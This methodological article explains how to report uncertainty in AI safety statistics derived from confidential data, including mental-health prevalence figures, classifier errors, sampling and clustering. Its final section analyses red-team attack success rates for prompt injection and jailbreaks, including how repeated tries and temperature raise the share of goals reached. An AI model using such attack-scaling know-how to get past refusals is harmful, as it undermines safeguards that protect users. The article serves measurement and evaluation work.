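# Reporting uncertainty for AI safety statistics derived from confidential data

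## The figures and the data behind them

AI companies publish safety statistics about their systems, such as how many users show signs of a mental health crisis, how often a model's replies break the company's rules, and how many attacks get past its defences. Many are based on data that nobody outside the company can see, including private conversations, security test logs and internal incident records. Like all statistics, they contain some error. Reporting their uncertainty means telling the reader how large that error may be and where it comes from.

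OpenAI published a widely quoted set of such figures on 27 October 2025 in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, a post about how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. It estimated that around 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain suicidal indicators. OpenAI reported that an update had cut undesired responses (replies that fall short of its own standard for such conversations) by an estimated 65% compared with the version of 15 August.

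The 0.15% figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the 0.05% figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts, so a reader cannot convert one into the other. The 65% reduction is given without a starting level, so it could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% of replies or from 1% to 0.35%.

OpenAI warned that because these events are so rare, small changes in how they are measured can shift the result a good deal, and that its estimates "may change materially" as its definitions and methods mature. A footnote adds that a system that catches a useful share of the real cases will also raise some false alarms. OpenAI compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If the test wrongly flags one healthy person in a thousand, then among 10,000 people it flags about ten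 who are healthy and at most one who is sick.

But the post gives no interval around these shares, no count of the conversations examined, and no rate of false alarms or missed cases. Readers learn that the 0.15% figure could change, but not whether 0.05% or 0.4% would be surprising.

The post also doesn't give a total number of users, so reporters used the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced earlier that month. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* multiplied that total by the post's percentages to get 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million whose conversations indicate plans to harm themselves. The figure of over a million then appeared in headlines, including ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) and Dawn's *Over a million people every week show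 ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* (2025). Dawn's headline also dropped OpenAI's qualifiers, changing indicators of *potential* planning to suicidal intent.

Researchers have since reused the figures. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), a clinical paper on delusions linked to chatbots, repeats both totals and rightly notes that they come from the company without external validation. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) assumed that the 0.15% held for every major chatbot through 2024 and 2025. They combined it with estimates of American user numbers and with OpenAI's test scores to estimate that there were about 4 million conversations in 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. The test scores push this estimate upward because they came from deliberately hard cases, whose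 error rates OpenAI had said do not represent ordinary traffic. Any error in the 0.15% also carries directly into the estimate.

### Where the data come from and why they stay secret

The October figures are based on user data, both conversations and traces such as the time people spend on a product. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report that accompanied a new model, gives a more elaborate example. OpenAI took recent conversations with an older model, removed identifying details, had the new model write a new final reply to each, and labelled those replies automatically. It estimated that about 0.056% of the new model's turns would count as potential violations of its harassment policy. Because the method leaves out the other safeguards around the model, OpenAI expected the real rate to be lower. It also acknowledged "sometimes significant biases", which it found when it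 tried the method on the older model and the results differed from that model's actual traffic.

Red-team logs come from red teaming, in which people or programs try to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the share of hostile prompts that each model refused, with 95% intervals in brackets. The intervals apply to a set of prompts that attacking models wrote to beat earlier models. OpenAI notes that those earlier models' scores do not represent their performance on real traffic.

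Incident records are reports of harm that has already happened or nearly happened. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count of them mixes together how willing people are to report, how widely people use the system, and how often each use does harm. Many official reports are not public. The EU's AI Act sends reports of serious incidents to authorities that have no mandate to publish them, and California's law on frontier AI doesn't require public disclosure either. Public databases therefore rely on news reports, with odd results. When the same researchers searched one database for cases of chatbots and self-harm, the assessed number of harms rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Two composite entries account for nearly all of the increase, and one of them is OpenAI's own statement about suicidal users.

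Companies withhold such data for three main reasons, and each leads to a different treatment of the numbers. One is personal privacy. People tell chatbots about their health, marriages and crimes, so analysts remove names, use software instead of staff to read the conversations, and publish only totals, sometimes with random noise added. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's model Claude, used automatic classifiers to process the transcripts, and no human reviewed the raw text. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) ran its labelling model inside a closed computing environment so that no user data left it.

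Security is a second reason for keeping data confidential. People could use a log of successful attacks to repeat them, so a developer may publish the success rate but withhold the prompts, which leaves readers unable to judge how hard the attacks were. The third reason is trade secrecy. User totals, traffic volumes and the workings of a labelling system have commercial value, so companies that protect them tend to publish shares and relative changes without the underlying counts. Privacy measures can alter the figure itself, while security and commercial secrecy mostly remove the information readers need to judge it.

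### From raw record to published number

Bias is error that pushes a figure in one direction and does not shrink as the analyst counts more data. Random error can push it in either direction. The most familiar kind is sampling error, the chance variation that comes from counting a sample instead of the whole population. Raw records usually go through eight steps before they become a published number, though not always in the same order, and the steps differ in which kind of error they introduce.

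Collection determines which events are recorded, and its errors are mostly bias. A log may lack chats that users deleted, or cover an unusual period. The data for *Who's in Charge?* run from 12 to 19 December 2025, and people may well use a chatbot differently in the week before Christmas than in March. The next stage is exclusion, in which analysts drop records that look irrelevant, broken or off limits. The same study sampled 1,499,397 interactions and kept 110,233 (7.35%) after screening. Screening saves a lot of work, but any real cases it discards bias the count downward unless someone checks a sample of the discards.

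Sampling adds random error, and also bias if the sample is not truly random. The rarer the event, the larger the random error relative to the figure. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes early measurements from A/B tests, live trials in which different users get different versions of a model. Undesired replies in sensitive conversations were so rare, and the trials so small, that the results had "wide error bars". The addendum gives the results in words, such as a slight improvement with "low statistical confidence", and does not include the error bars.

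Labelling can add both kinds of error, and for rare events it is often the biggest concern. The labeller is now usually a classifier built from a language model, which is given a definition and used to check each record against it. Its mistakes can be systematic. On a test of hateful content, GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 where its predecessor had scored 0.943, and OpenAI traced the low score to requests to translate hateful text, which do not break its rules. Human labellers are also imperfect. The clinicians who judged ChatGPT's replies for the October 2025 post agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

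Researchers often defend a classifier by showing that it agrees with people. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* reports a kappa of 0.743 between its classifier and the consensus of two human reviewers (kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect). The paper takes this to suggest that the remaining disagreements reflect real ambiguity and not systematic error. Kappa alone cannot establish that, because a classifier that undercounts cases can have the same kappa as one that overcounts them.

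Aggregation turns labelled records into a share of messages, users or some other unit, and the choice of unit can itself create bias. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 10,000, and one flagged message is enough to count its sender. Someone who sends 100 harmless messages in a week then has about a 1% chance of being counted, if the mistakes are independent. That is several times larger than the shares OpenAI published for users. OpenAI's post does not explain how the company got from messages to users, so readers cannot tell from it whether the user figures have this problem.

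Privacy protection can add random error, bias or both. Deliberate noise is easier to allow for because, as the privacy researcher Ted explains in *Don't worry, your data's noisy*, only the random draw is secret, so a publisher can disclose the distribution it came from. A cap on how much one person may contribute to a total is harder to allow for, since the size of the loss depends on data that readers cannot see. Undisclosed changes are harder still. Ted's example is the US Census Bureau, which swapped records between households in its 2000 and 2010 releases without publishing the details, so users could not measure the resulting errors. Removing names can also introduce errors. OpenAI suspected that its de-identification had led its labeller to see fabricated facts where there were none, perhaps more often for one model than for another.

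Rounding can add substantial uncertainty to very small percentages. A share of 0.07%, rounded to the nearest hundredth of a percent, could be anything from 0.065% to 0.075%, which at 800 million users is a range of 520,000 to 600,000 people. OpenAI's figure for messages with signs of psychosis or mania is 0.01%. If it was rounded the same way, the unrounded result could be anywhere between 0.005% and 0.015%, a threefold range. Across many figures, rounding to the nearest value produces errors in both directions without favoring either, whereas always rounding down would bias the results downward.

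The last step, deciding what to publish, can bias the public picture even if every published figure is sound. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes Steven Adler, who led safety projects at OpenAI until late 2024, on the tendency of AI companies to publish what reflects well on them. It also points out that the subtitle of the October post announces a success, the 65% to 80% reduction in poor responses. Some unfavorable information is published too. The same post contained the alarming figure of a million that reporters picked up, and the GPT-5.1 addendum discloses a possible step backward on emotional reliance. Still, outsiders cannot tell how many figures remain unpublished.

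### How a narrow interval can surround a wrong number

An invented log illustrates the effect of labelling errors. Suppose a developer draws one million conversations at random from a much larger set and runs a classifier over them to find one kind of event. Suppose also that we know which conversations truly contain the event, though this never happens in practice.

| | True cases | Not cases | Total |
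|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 800 | 700 | 1,500 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 998,300 | 998,500 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Sensitivity, also called recall (the term in OpenAI's footnote), is the share of true cases that the classifier flags, here 800 of 1,000 (80%). Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag, here 998,300 of 999,000 (99.93%). Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are true cases, here 800 of 1,500 (53%). Nearly half of the flagged conversations are harmless, even though the classifier is right about more than 99.9% of harmless conversations, because harmless conversations far outnumber true cases.

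The event actually occurs in 0.10% of conversations (its prevalence). A developer who publishes the share of conversations flagged will report 0.15%, which is 50% higher.

A confidence interval is a range built by a method that covers the true value in a stated share of repetitions, usually 95%, provided its assumptions hold. For 1,500 flags in a million conversations, the standard calculation gives a narrow interval, roughly 0.142% to 0.158%, but the true value lies far outside it. With only 10,000 conversations and 15 flags, the interval would run from about 0.08% to 0.25% and would happen to include the true value. The extra data made the developer more certain of how often the classifier raises a flag, but not of the true rate. The calculation assumes that every label is correct, and counting more conversations doesn't test that assumption. Analysts can correct for the classifier's errors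 if they have measured them on records that people checked carefully.

If the data were public, a sceptical reader could check some of this by reading a few hundred flagged records, and would discover the 53% figure. The reader of a confidential statistic has only the published statement. If that statement omits the classifier's error rates, the reader can't tell whether a reported 0.15% with a narrow interval reflects a true share of 0.15% or 0.10%.

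Public data can only partly replace confidential data. OpenAI tested one public source, WildChat, a collection of chats that users had agreed to share. It sampled roughly 100,000 of them, had five of its recent models write new final replies, and graded the results on 19 kinds of misbehaviour. Outsiders can repeat those steps, but people who volunteer their chats may leave out the sensitive ones. OpenAI measured how much that matters by using its recent private traffic as the ground truth, which no outsider could do. Outsiders also cannot repeat the main test of OpenAI's forecasting method, so they must take its result on trust. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that replaying old conversations with a new model predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, for kinds of misbehaviour whose real rate moved by a factor of at least 1.5. A forecast from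 deliberately difficult prompts was right 54% of the time. This is good evidence that a company can check its own estimates against what happens later.

Outsiders can also test the product, but the two sides may then measure different things. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that less than 2% of them use it for over three hours at a stretch, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). On the same day, the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American non-profit Common Sense Media, published its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. Its testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating from more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no alert reached the parent. OpenAI replied that a new link can take hours to become active and that most of the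 tests had probably ended by then, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026). Common Sense Media answered that some of the links were old enough, and that none of the test accounts had produced a timely alert. Only OpenAI has the records to count how often an alert followed such a conversation in real linked accounts, which would settle much of the dispute.

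## Defining what is counted and computing the sampling error

An interval around a figure means little until readers know what the figure is supposed to measure. This is the estimand, or target quantity. To define it, an analyst has to specify the event, population, unit of counting, period and product. The table specifies them for OpenAI's figure on suicidal planning and for the invented log of a million conversations.

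| | ChatGPT figure of 0.15% | Invented log |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | One kind of event, as a careful human reader would judge it |
| Population | People active in a given week | Conversations held by adults |
| Unit | User | Conversation |
| Period | One week, dates not given | 2 to 8 March |
| Product | ChatGPT, plans not given | One chatbot, consumer plans only |

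The event usually needs the most careful definition, because it can be either what the user writes or how the model replies. Mengesha and colleagues offer a template that separates the two by counting the risk events that occur in a stated time among subjects who encounter some opportunity for harm. In their estimate of harmful chatbot replies, the opportunity is a conversation in which an American user seeks support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the risk event is the harmful reply.

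They then needed the number of such conversations, and used OpenAI's figure of 0.15%. But that figure counts users, who may each have several such conversations, and it leaves out anyone who seeks support over suicidal thoughts without explicit signs of a plan or intent. Even with perfect labelling, it would probably be too low for their question.

A share also needs an unambiguous denominator. The guide to Signals, OpenAI's public dataset on ChatGPT use, handles this well by defining each column formally. For instance, P(age group | month, topic) is the share of a topic's messages in a given month that come from each age group. The share of an age group's messages that concern a topic is a different quantity. Young adults could send half of all messages about self-harm even if only one in a thousand of their messages concerned it.

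### Users, conversations and messages

Suppose that 1,000 people use a chatbot in one week, hold 2,500 conversations and send 25,000 messages. Two of the users mention plans to harm themselves, one in a single message and the other in 20 messages spread over nine conversations. Such mentions come from 0.2% of users and appear in 0.4% of conversations and 0.08% of messages. If the second person had sent only one such message, the user rate would be the same, but the message rate would be about a tenth as high.

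The user rate helps estimate how many people may need help, while the message rate is more useful for planning a safeguard that checks every message. OpenAI published both for signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, at 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports weekly traffic in July 2025 of 18 billion messages from 700 million users, or about 26 each. At that volume, the two rates correspond to about a million users and 5.4 million messages, or roughly five flagged messages per flagged user. The rates and the usage totals are a few months apart, so this is only a plausibility check.

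The sampling method has to match the unit being counted. For their main sample, Chatterji and colleagues picked about 1.1 million conversations at random and then one message from each. A message in a 100-message conversation was therefore a hundredth as likely to be picked as a message that stood alone. OpenAI later drew uniformly from all messages instead, which changed some of the reported shares, according to its *Download data and methodology*. The choice could matter more for safety statistics, because some models behave worse as a conversation gets longer. A sample that underweights long conversations would make such a model look better than it is.

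### From a week to a year

Reporters converted OpenAI's 0.15% figure to 1.2 million people a week. The yearly total could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if the same people are counted every week, to 62.4 million, if nobody is counted twice. It equals the sum of the weekly counts divided by the average number of weeks each person is counted, so an average of ten weeks would give about 6.2 million. OpenAI's post does not give that average, so readers cannot calculate a yearly total from the weekly figure.

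The denominator changes with the time period as well, since more people use a product at some point in a year than in any single week. The word "active" also needs a definition. For its regional growth figures, OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) counts a user as active if they sent a message in the seven days before the start of the month.

The recurrence problem affects Mengesha and colleagues' estimate of about 12 million relevant American conversations in 2025, which they scaled up from the weekly share. They acknowledge that one user may hold several such conversations, and that a conversation lasting more than a week may be counted twice. Their total is closer to a count of user-weeks, meaning one person in one week. Given their estimate of 243 million weekly American users in December 2025, the total could represent anywhere from about 365,000 to 12 million people.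 Recurrence doesn't invalidate their comparison of 2024 with 2025, provided people recurred about equally often in both years.

A developer could estimate the rate per person by counting distinct accounts over a year, but it would have to keep records for that long and link them by user, which privacy rules often prevent. *Who's in Charge?*, the study of Claude conversations, analyzes each conversation separately, so readers cannot convert its rates per conversation into rates per person.

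### Who is missing from the data

Coverage is the part of the population that the sample could have reached. A larger sample does nothing for the people outside it.

Chatterji and colleagues give an unusually full list of what they left out. They dropped users who had opted out of sharing messages for model training, users who gave their age as under 18, people who were not logged in, deleted conversations, and accounts that were deactivated or banned. Business and education plans were also outside the study. Their subject was economic use, for which most of these omissions do modest harm. A safety team that drew its sample in the same way would have more to worry about:

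- **Banned accounts.** A misuse rate that omits them leaves out people whom the company has already caught, and so comes out too low.
- **Deleted chats.** People may well delete their most private conversations first, which would lower a rate of distress.
- **Minors.** Most of the well-known suicides in which a chatbot allegedly played a part involved teenagers, as Mengesha and colleagues point out.
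- **Business customers.** Work chats probably contain little personal distress, so a rate for consumer plans is likely to overstate the rate for all traffic.
- **Opted-out users.** They may care more about privacy than others do, but it is hard to guess which way their absence pushes a figure.

OpenAI's October 2025 post does not say which of these exclusions, if any, apply to its mental health figures.

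More recent usage data have similar limits. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) runs to September 2026 and covers the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. It excludes enterprise accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding product, and says that it therefore "likely underrepresents business and technical use cases". OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) also excludes education products and says that the data understate total use at work and in education. An Anthropic dataset linked to *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* covers one week of February 2026 and is labelled "Claude AI (Free, Pro, and Max)", so it excludes business plans too. *Who's in Charge?* also uses consumer chats and screens out users with evident malicious intent. That makes sense for a study of how AI affects people's autonomy, but it makes the sample useless for measuring misuse.

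A classifier that works poorly in some languages can create a gap in coverage that doesn't appear in any list of exclusions. By June 2026, more than half of ChatGPT's active users mainly used a language other than English. If a classifier doesn't work in Burmese, for example, it may label nearly all Burmese chats as non-cases, which lowers the published rate without any indication of why. The developer can instead exclude those chats and disclose that it did so, which narrows the coverage.

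Samples of people who chose to respond may not represent all users. Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude chats for a limited time, so to study trends over a year, *Who's in Charge?* used more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The study warns that such data "may over-represent problematic interactions". The mix of people who leave ratings can also change. Suppose 1,000 rated chats include 100 sensitive ones, and the other 900 are mostly complaints about simple errors. If a better model cuts those 900 to 400, the sensitive share doubles from 10% to 20%, although the number of sensitive chats is the same. The study mentions this as one possible reason for the rising trend it found.

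Surveys have the same weakness, even when people are invited at random. Anthropic (2026) invited a random sample of Claude users to a survey about work, and linked about 9,700 respondents to their usage. Roughly 30% of them had computer or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers. Anthropic says the survey does not represent the general population. Public collections of chats don't solve this problem either, because they "skew toward more casual use", according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026).

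A list of exclusions lets readers judge whether a figure may be too high or too low. To judge by how much, they also need at least the share of traffic that was excluded, which an analyst can use to calculate numerical bounds.

### The interval around a rare share

In the invented log, 1,500 of 1,000,000 conversations were flagged, or 0.15%. Once the developer has defined the target, it can compute an interval around that share. If each conversation is an independent random draw from a much larger set, the sampling error depends only on these two counts.

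Kao and Reiter (2026), in *Interval Estimation for Binomial Proportions Under Differential Privacy*, set out the two usual formulas. Write p̂ for the observed share, n for the number of records, and z for 1.96, the multiplier for 95% confidence. The Wald interval, the one in most introductory textbooks, is

p̂ ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n )

and the Wilson interval is

[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

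The Wald interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed share, computing the standard error from that share. The Wilson interval contains every possible true share p for which the observed share lies within 1.96 standard errors of p, computing the standard error from p. Solving that condition for p gives the longer formula.

The Wald and Wilson intervals differ noticeably when cases are few. If a classifier flags 2 conversations out of 10,000, the Wald interval runs from −0.008% to 0.048%, which includes impossible negative shares, while the Wilson interval runs from 0.005% to 0.073%. If it flags none, the Wald interval shrinks to the single point 0%, which implies certainty that the event never happens. When the true rate is 1 in 10,000, about 37% of samples of 10,000 conversations contain no cases, and the Wald interval excludes the true rate in all of them. A nominal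 95% Wald interval therefore covers the true rate only about 63% of the time. The Wilson interval always stays between 0% and 100% and has some width even when no cases are found, so some researchers recommend it, although Kao and Reiter note that Wald remains widely used.

For the invented log, the Wilson interval (0.1426% to 0.1578%) and the Wald interval (0.1424% to 0.1576%) are nearly the same. Both become 0.142% to 0.158% when the limits are rounded outward so that the printed range is never narrower than the computed one. A developer may as well use Wilson throughout and not have to decide when a count is too small for Wald.

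For rare events, precision depends much more on the number of cases than on the number of records. The margin of error is roughly 1.96/√x of the estimate, where x is the number of cases, so 1,500 cases give a margin of about ±5% of the estimate, and a margin of ±10% requires about 384. Signals classifies 100,000 messages a month, which is ample for common topics such as writing. An event that occurs in 0.01% of messages would appear about ten times, and the Wilson interval would run from 0.005% to 0.018%, so its upper limit would be more than three times its lower limit. Breakdowns by country or age are even less precise, and OpenAI's guide warns that series built on small parts of the sample are more variable.

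### When no cases turn up

A count of zero still puts an upper limit on the rate. If the true share is p, the chance that n independent records contain no case is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that keeps this chance at 5% or more is about −ln(0.05)/n, or 2.996/n. The one-sided 95% upper limit is therefore about 3/n, known as the rule of three. The two-sided 95% Wilson interval at zero has an upper end of about 3.84/n.

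Ten thousand conversations without a case thus rule out rates above about 0.03%, or 1 in 3,300. To support a claim of less than one in a million, a developer needs 3 million conversations without a case. *Who's in Charge?* analysed about 1.5 million conversations and detected no user who had acted on a borrowed moral judgement and shown it in the conversation, so the rule gives an upper limit of about two in a million. That limit applies only to cases the method can detect. The study points out that people may never notice such an effect, or never return to the conversation to mention it.

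### Several conversations from one person

All these formulas assume that records are independent, but one person's conversations tend to be similar. Someone who writes about a crisis on Monday may well write about it again on Tuesday. A simple random sample of a million conversations from a service with hundreds of millions of users would seldom include the same person twice, so this dependence would have little effect. The effect is larger when analysts sample users first and then take several conversations from each.

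Let m be the number of conversations per user and ρ (rho) the correlation between the labels of two conversations by the same person. Each label has variance σ². The sum over one user's conversations has m variances and m(m − 1) covariances of size ρσ², so its variance is mσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]. Independent conversations would give mσ². The ratio of the two is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

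Suppose the developer of the invented log got its million conversations by drawing 400,000 users at random and taking all their conversations for the week, 2.5 on average, and that ρ is 0.3. For a rare event, this means that if one of a user's conversations is flagged, any other has about a 30% chance of being flagged, compared with 0.15% for a random conversation. The design effect is 1 + 1.5 × 0.3 = 1.45. The interval widens by a factor of the square root of this, about 1.20, and now runs from 0.141% to 0.159%. The million conversations give about as much information as 690,000 independent ones.

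The formula assumes that every user holds the same number of conversations, but on a real service a few people write far more than the rest. Suppose 360,000 of the users hold one conversation each and 40,000 hold 16 each. The total is still a million and the average is still 2.5, but m should now be the sum of each user's squared conversation count divided by the total number of conversations, which is 10.6. With the same ρ, the design effect rises to 3.9, and the interval is almost twice as wide as the simple one. A developer with access to the log can avoid the formula by resampling whole users many times and measuring how much the share varies.

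Real samples can be more clustered than this. One of the samples that Chatterji and colleagues used holds 1.58 million messages from about 130,000 users, or about 12 each. If ρ were also 0.3 in that sample, it would give the same precision as around 360,000 independent messages, or fewer if the number of messages per user were uneven. For another analysis, they took at most six messages from each user. This cap limits the clustering, but it also gives heavy users less weight than they have in the traffic, so the result needs reweighting if the target is a share of all messages.

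Clustering can also make the upper limit from the rule of three too low. If 400 testers each hold 25 conversations and no case occurs, the rule gives a limit of 3/10,000, or 0.03%. But if each tester's conversations are nearly identical, the effective sample size is 400, and the limit is 3/400, or 0.75%.

### Whether a complete count has sampling error

Sometimes a developer runs its classifier over every conversation of the week. Whether the result has sampling error then depends on the claim, and a claim about only that week's log has none. The standard correction for sampling a large part of a finite set multiplies the width of the interval by √(1 − n/N), where n is the sample size and N is the size of the set. Sampling half the log therefore narrows the interval by about 29%, and counting all of it reduces the width to zero. Chatterji and colleagues report an exact count of 2,627 million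 consumer messages a day in late June 2025, alongside an estimate from a classified sample that 716 million of them concerned work.

But people rarely care about one past week for its own sake. A regulator who reads that 0.15% of conversations show an event will take it as a property of the system, likely to hold next month with somewhat different users. Even a complete count is subject to chance when used this way, because the week is only one of many outcomes that could have occurred. If 1,500 events occur independently in a full log of a million conversations, the usual Poisson model for counts gives a margin of about ±76 events, so the rate again ranges from roughly 0.142% to 0.158%. Clustering by user widens this range, as before.

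That margin does not include real change from week to week, which can't be measured from a single week's data. Anthropic's usage data show how much use can vary. Personal use makes up about 35% of Claude conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends, when more people seek emotional support and medical advice. Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Anthropic used to base each of its usage reports on a seven-day sample and now samples continuously, which better supports statements about use in general.

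Suppose the invented developer repeats its count in four separate weeks and gets 0.12%, 0.15%, 0.15% and 0.18%. The average is still 0.15%. An interval based on the spread between the weeks runs from about 0.11% to 0.19%, using the larger multiplier of 3.18 that four values require. It is five times as wide as the interval from a single week, even though each weekly figure is based on a million conversations. It also assumes that the four weeks are typical of other weeks. If the developer replaces the model in the fifth week, the interval no longer describes the product people are using.

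## Figures from red-team logs

The intervals for user traffic assume that records were sampled at random, but the records in a red-team log depend on what the testers chose to try. Testers pick attacks they expect to succeed, learn from each reply, and reuse what worked. One may stop after three tries while another runs an automated attack all night. The share of successes therefore depends on the testers as well as the model, and it does not estimate how often ordinary users encounter the same behaviour.

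An attack success rate is the share of red-team attempts, or of attack goals, that a human or automated judge counts as successful. It has a definite meaning only if the publisher states the goals, the attacker's resources, the number of tries, the system's configuration and the criterion for success.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) gives most of these details for a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides malicious instructions in material that an AI agent reads while it works. The test used 40 coding scenarios. The attacker was Shade, a program from the security firm Gray Swan that had trained on the same scenarios against earlier models. It got 200 tries at each scenario. With the model's reasoning switched on and no additional safeguards, 0.56% of the tries succeeded.

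In September Anthropic reported on Opus 5 again, in its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, using the same 40 scenarios with 200 tries at each. The attack success rate was 2.68% with the old attacker and 90.93% with a stronger version of Shade that had trained for longer on more varied attacks. The rise to 2.68% probably comes from a filter, switched on for the September test, that passes some requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. That model answered 57% of them and had an attack success rate of 7.03% in the July test. A standard 95% interval around the July figure for Opus 5 (about 45 successes in 8,000 tries) runs from 0.42% to 0.75%, far below both later results.

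The attacker's strength can also change which model looks safer. Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 5 against the old Shade (9.26% versus 2.68%) but better against the new one (56.87% versus 90.93%).

People can disagree about what counts as a successful attack. In June 2026, a hacker announced a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, meaning a prompt that gets a model past its refusals, and Anthropic replied that it was not a real one, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Two logs can therefore record the same event differently, depending on whose definition the judge applies.

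### When two success rates can be compared

People mostly use these rates to compare models or attack methods. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published comparisons often don't support the conclusions drawn from them. They give two conditions that together are enough to make a comparison meaningful. The first is conceptual coherence, which requires that the quantities the two rates estimate be worth comparing. The second is measurement validity, which requires that each rate actually measure its quantity.

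They compare this to a drug trial. If more patients survive two years on a new drug than survive three years on the old one, that doesn't show the new drug is better. Enrolling more patients or running a significance test would not correct for the different time periods, since both deal only with chance.

Red-team studies often compare attack success rates that measure different quantities. The rate can be the probability that a single response to a randomly chosen goal is a success, or the probability that at least one of K responses is. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a 2023 paper in which Huang and colleagues reported 89% for their own attack method and 31% for a rival. The rival method used one response per goal, while the new method used 392 (eight from each of 49 configurations), from which a scoring program picked the most promising one for the judge. If 1% of tries at a goal succeed,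 the chance of at least one success in 392 is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. Much of the gap between 31% and 89% could therefore come from the different numbers of tries.

Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 2, an openly available model from Meta, with the same 100 harmful prompts. They collected 49 responses to each prompt in every configuration. The configurations differ in settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. In the larger of the two chat versions they tested, about 20% of single responses succeeded in nearly every configuration, except at the highest temperatures. But the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 tries rose steadily with temperature.

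The success probabilities of individual prompts explain the difference. At higher temperatures, many prompts became less likely to succeed on a given try, while others went from almost no chance to a small one. The average hardly changed, but a prompt with a small chance per try often succeeds at least once in 49 tries. For the smaller chat version, the single-response rate also rose more clearly, so temperature can affect the result of a single try too.

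Chouldechova and colleagues found the same mismatch in a large study of 17 attack methods, which allowed each method about 50 tries but gave the unaltered prompts only one. On the smaller Llama 2 model, the unaltered prompts succeeded 31% of the time. When Chouldechova's team gave them 50 tries as well, at a high temperature, 83% succeeded. In the original study, the best method scored 88% and most of the others scored below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% is weak evidence that the best method works better, but the original baseline was clearly too low for a fair comparison.

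Success rates that are counted the same way may still not measure what they are meant to. The same large study reported success rates above 80% for prompts about political activities, which OpenAI's policy restricts. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten prompts in that category and found that answering would clearly break the policy in one case and clearly not in two, while the other seven were borderline. They also cite a paper in which the choice of judge changed which model looked safer. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%. An analyst can correct for an imperfect judge, but needs the judge's error rates for each model separately.

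### What an average conceals over many tries

Suppose an attacker has 100 goals, and a single try succeeds 1% of the time on average. If every goal has the same 1% success rate and the tries are independent, the attacker can expect to reach about 63 of the goals with 100 tries at each (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%). But the same average could come from one goal where every try succeeds and 99 where none do. The attacker then reaches only one goal, however many tries they make.

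| Goals that produce the 1% average | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All 100 give way on 1% of tries | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| 10 give way on 10% of tries, 90 never | 1% | 6.5% | 10.0% |
| 1 gives way every time, 99 never | 1% | 1% | 1% |

In general, let p_g be the chance that one try succeeds on goal g, and G the number of goals. The expected share of goals reached within k tries is

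A(k) = 1 − (1/G) Σ (1 − p_g)ᵏ

Because (1 − p)ᵏ is a convex function of p, the share A(k) is largest when all goals are equally vulnerable and smallest when attacks on each goal either always succeed or always fail. An average success rate of p̄ per try therefore guarantees only that A(k) lies between p̄ and 1 − (1 − p̄)ᵏ, here between 1% and 63%. An attacker who learns from failures can exceed the upper limit, because the formula assumes that the chance of success stays the same from one try to the next.

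Real models fall between these extremes. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) analysed repeated attacks on several leading models of the time, using 159 harmful prompts. For each individual prompt, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula implies. For most models, though, the average of this chance across prompts fell much more slowly, because some prompts had tiny success rates and kept failing long after the others had succeeded.

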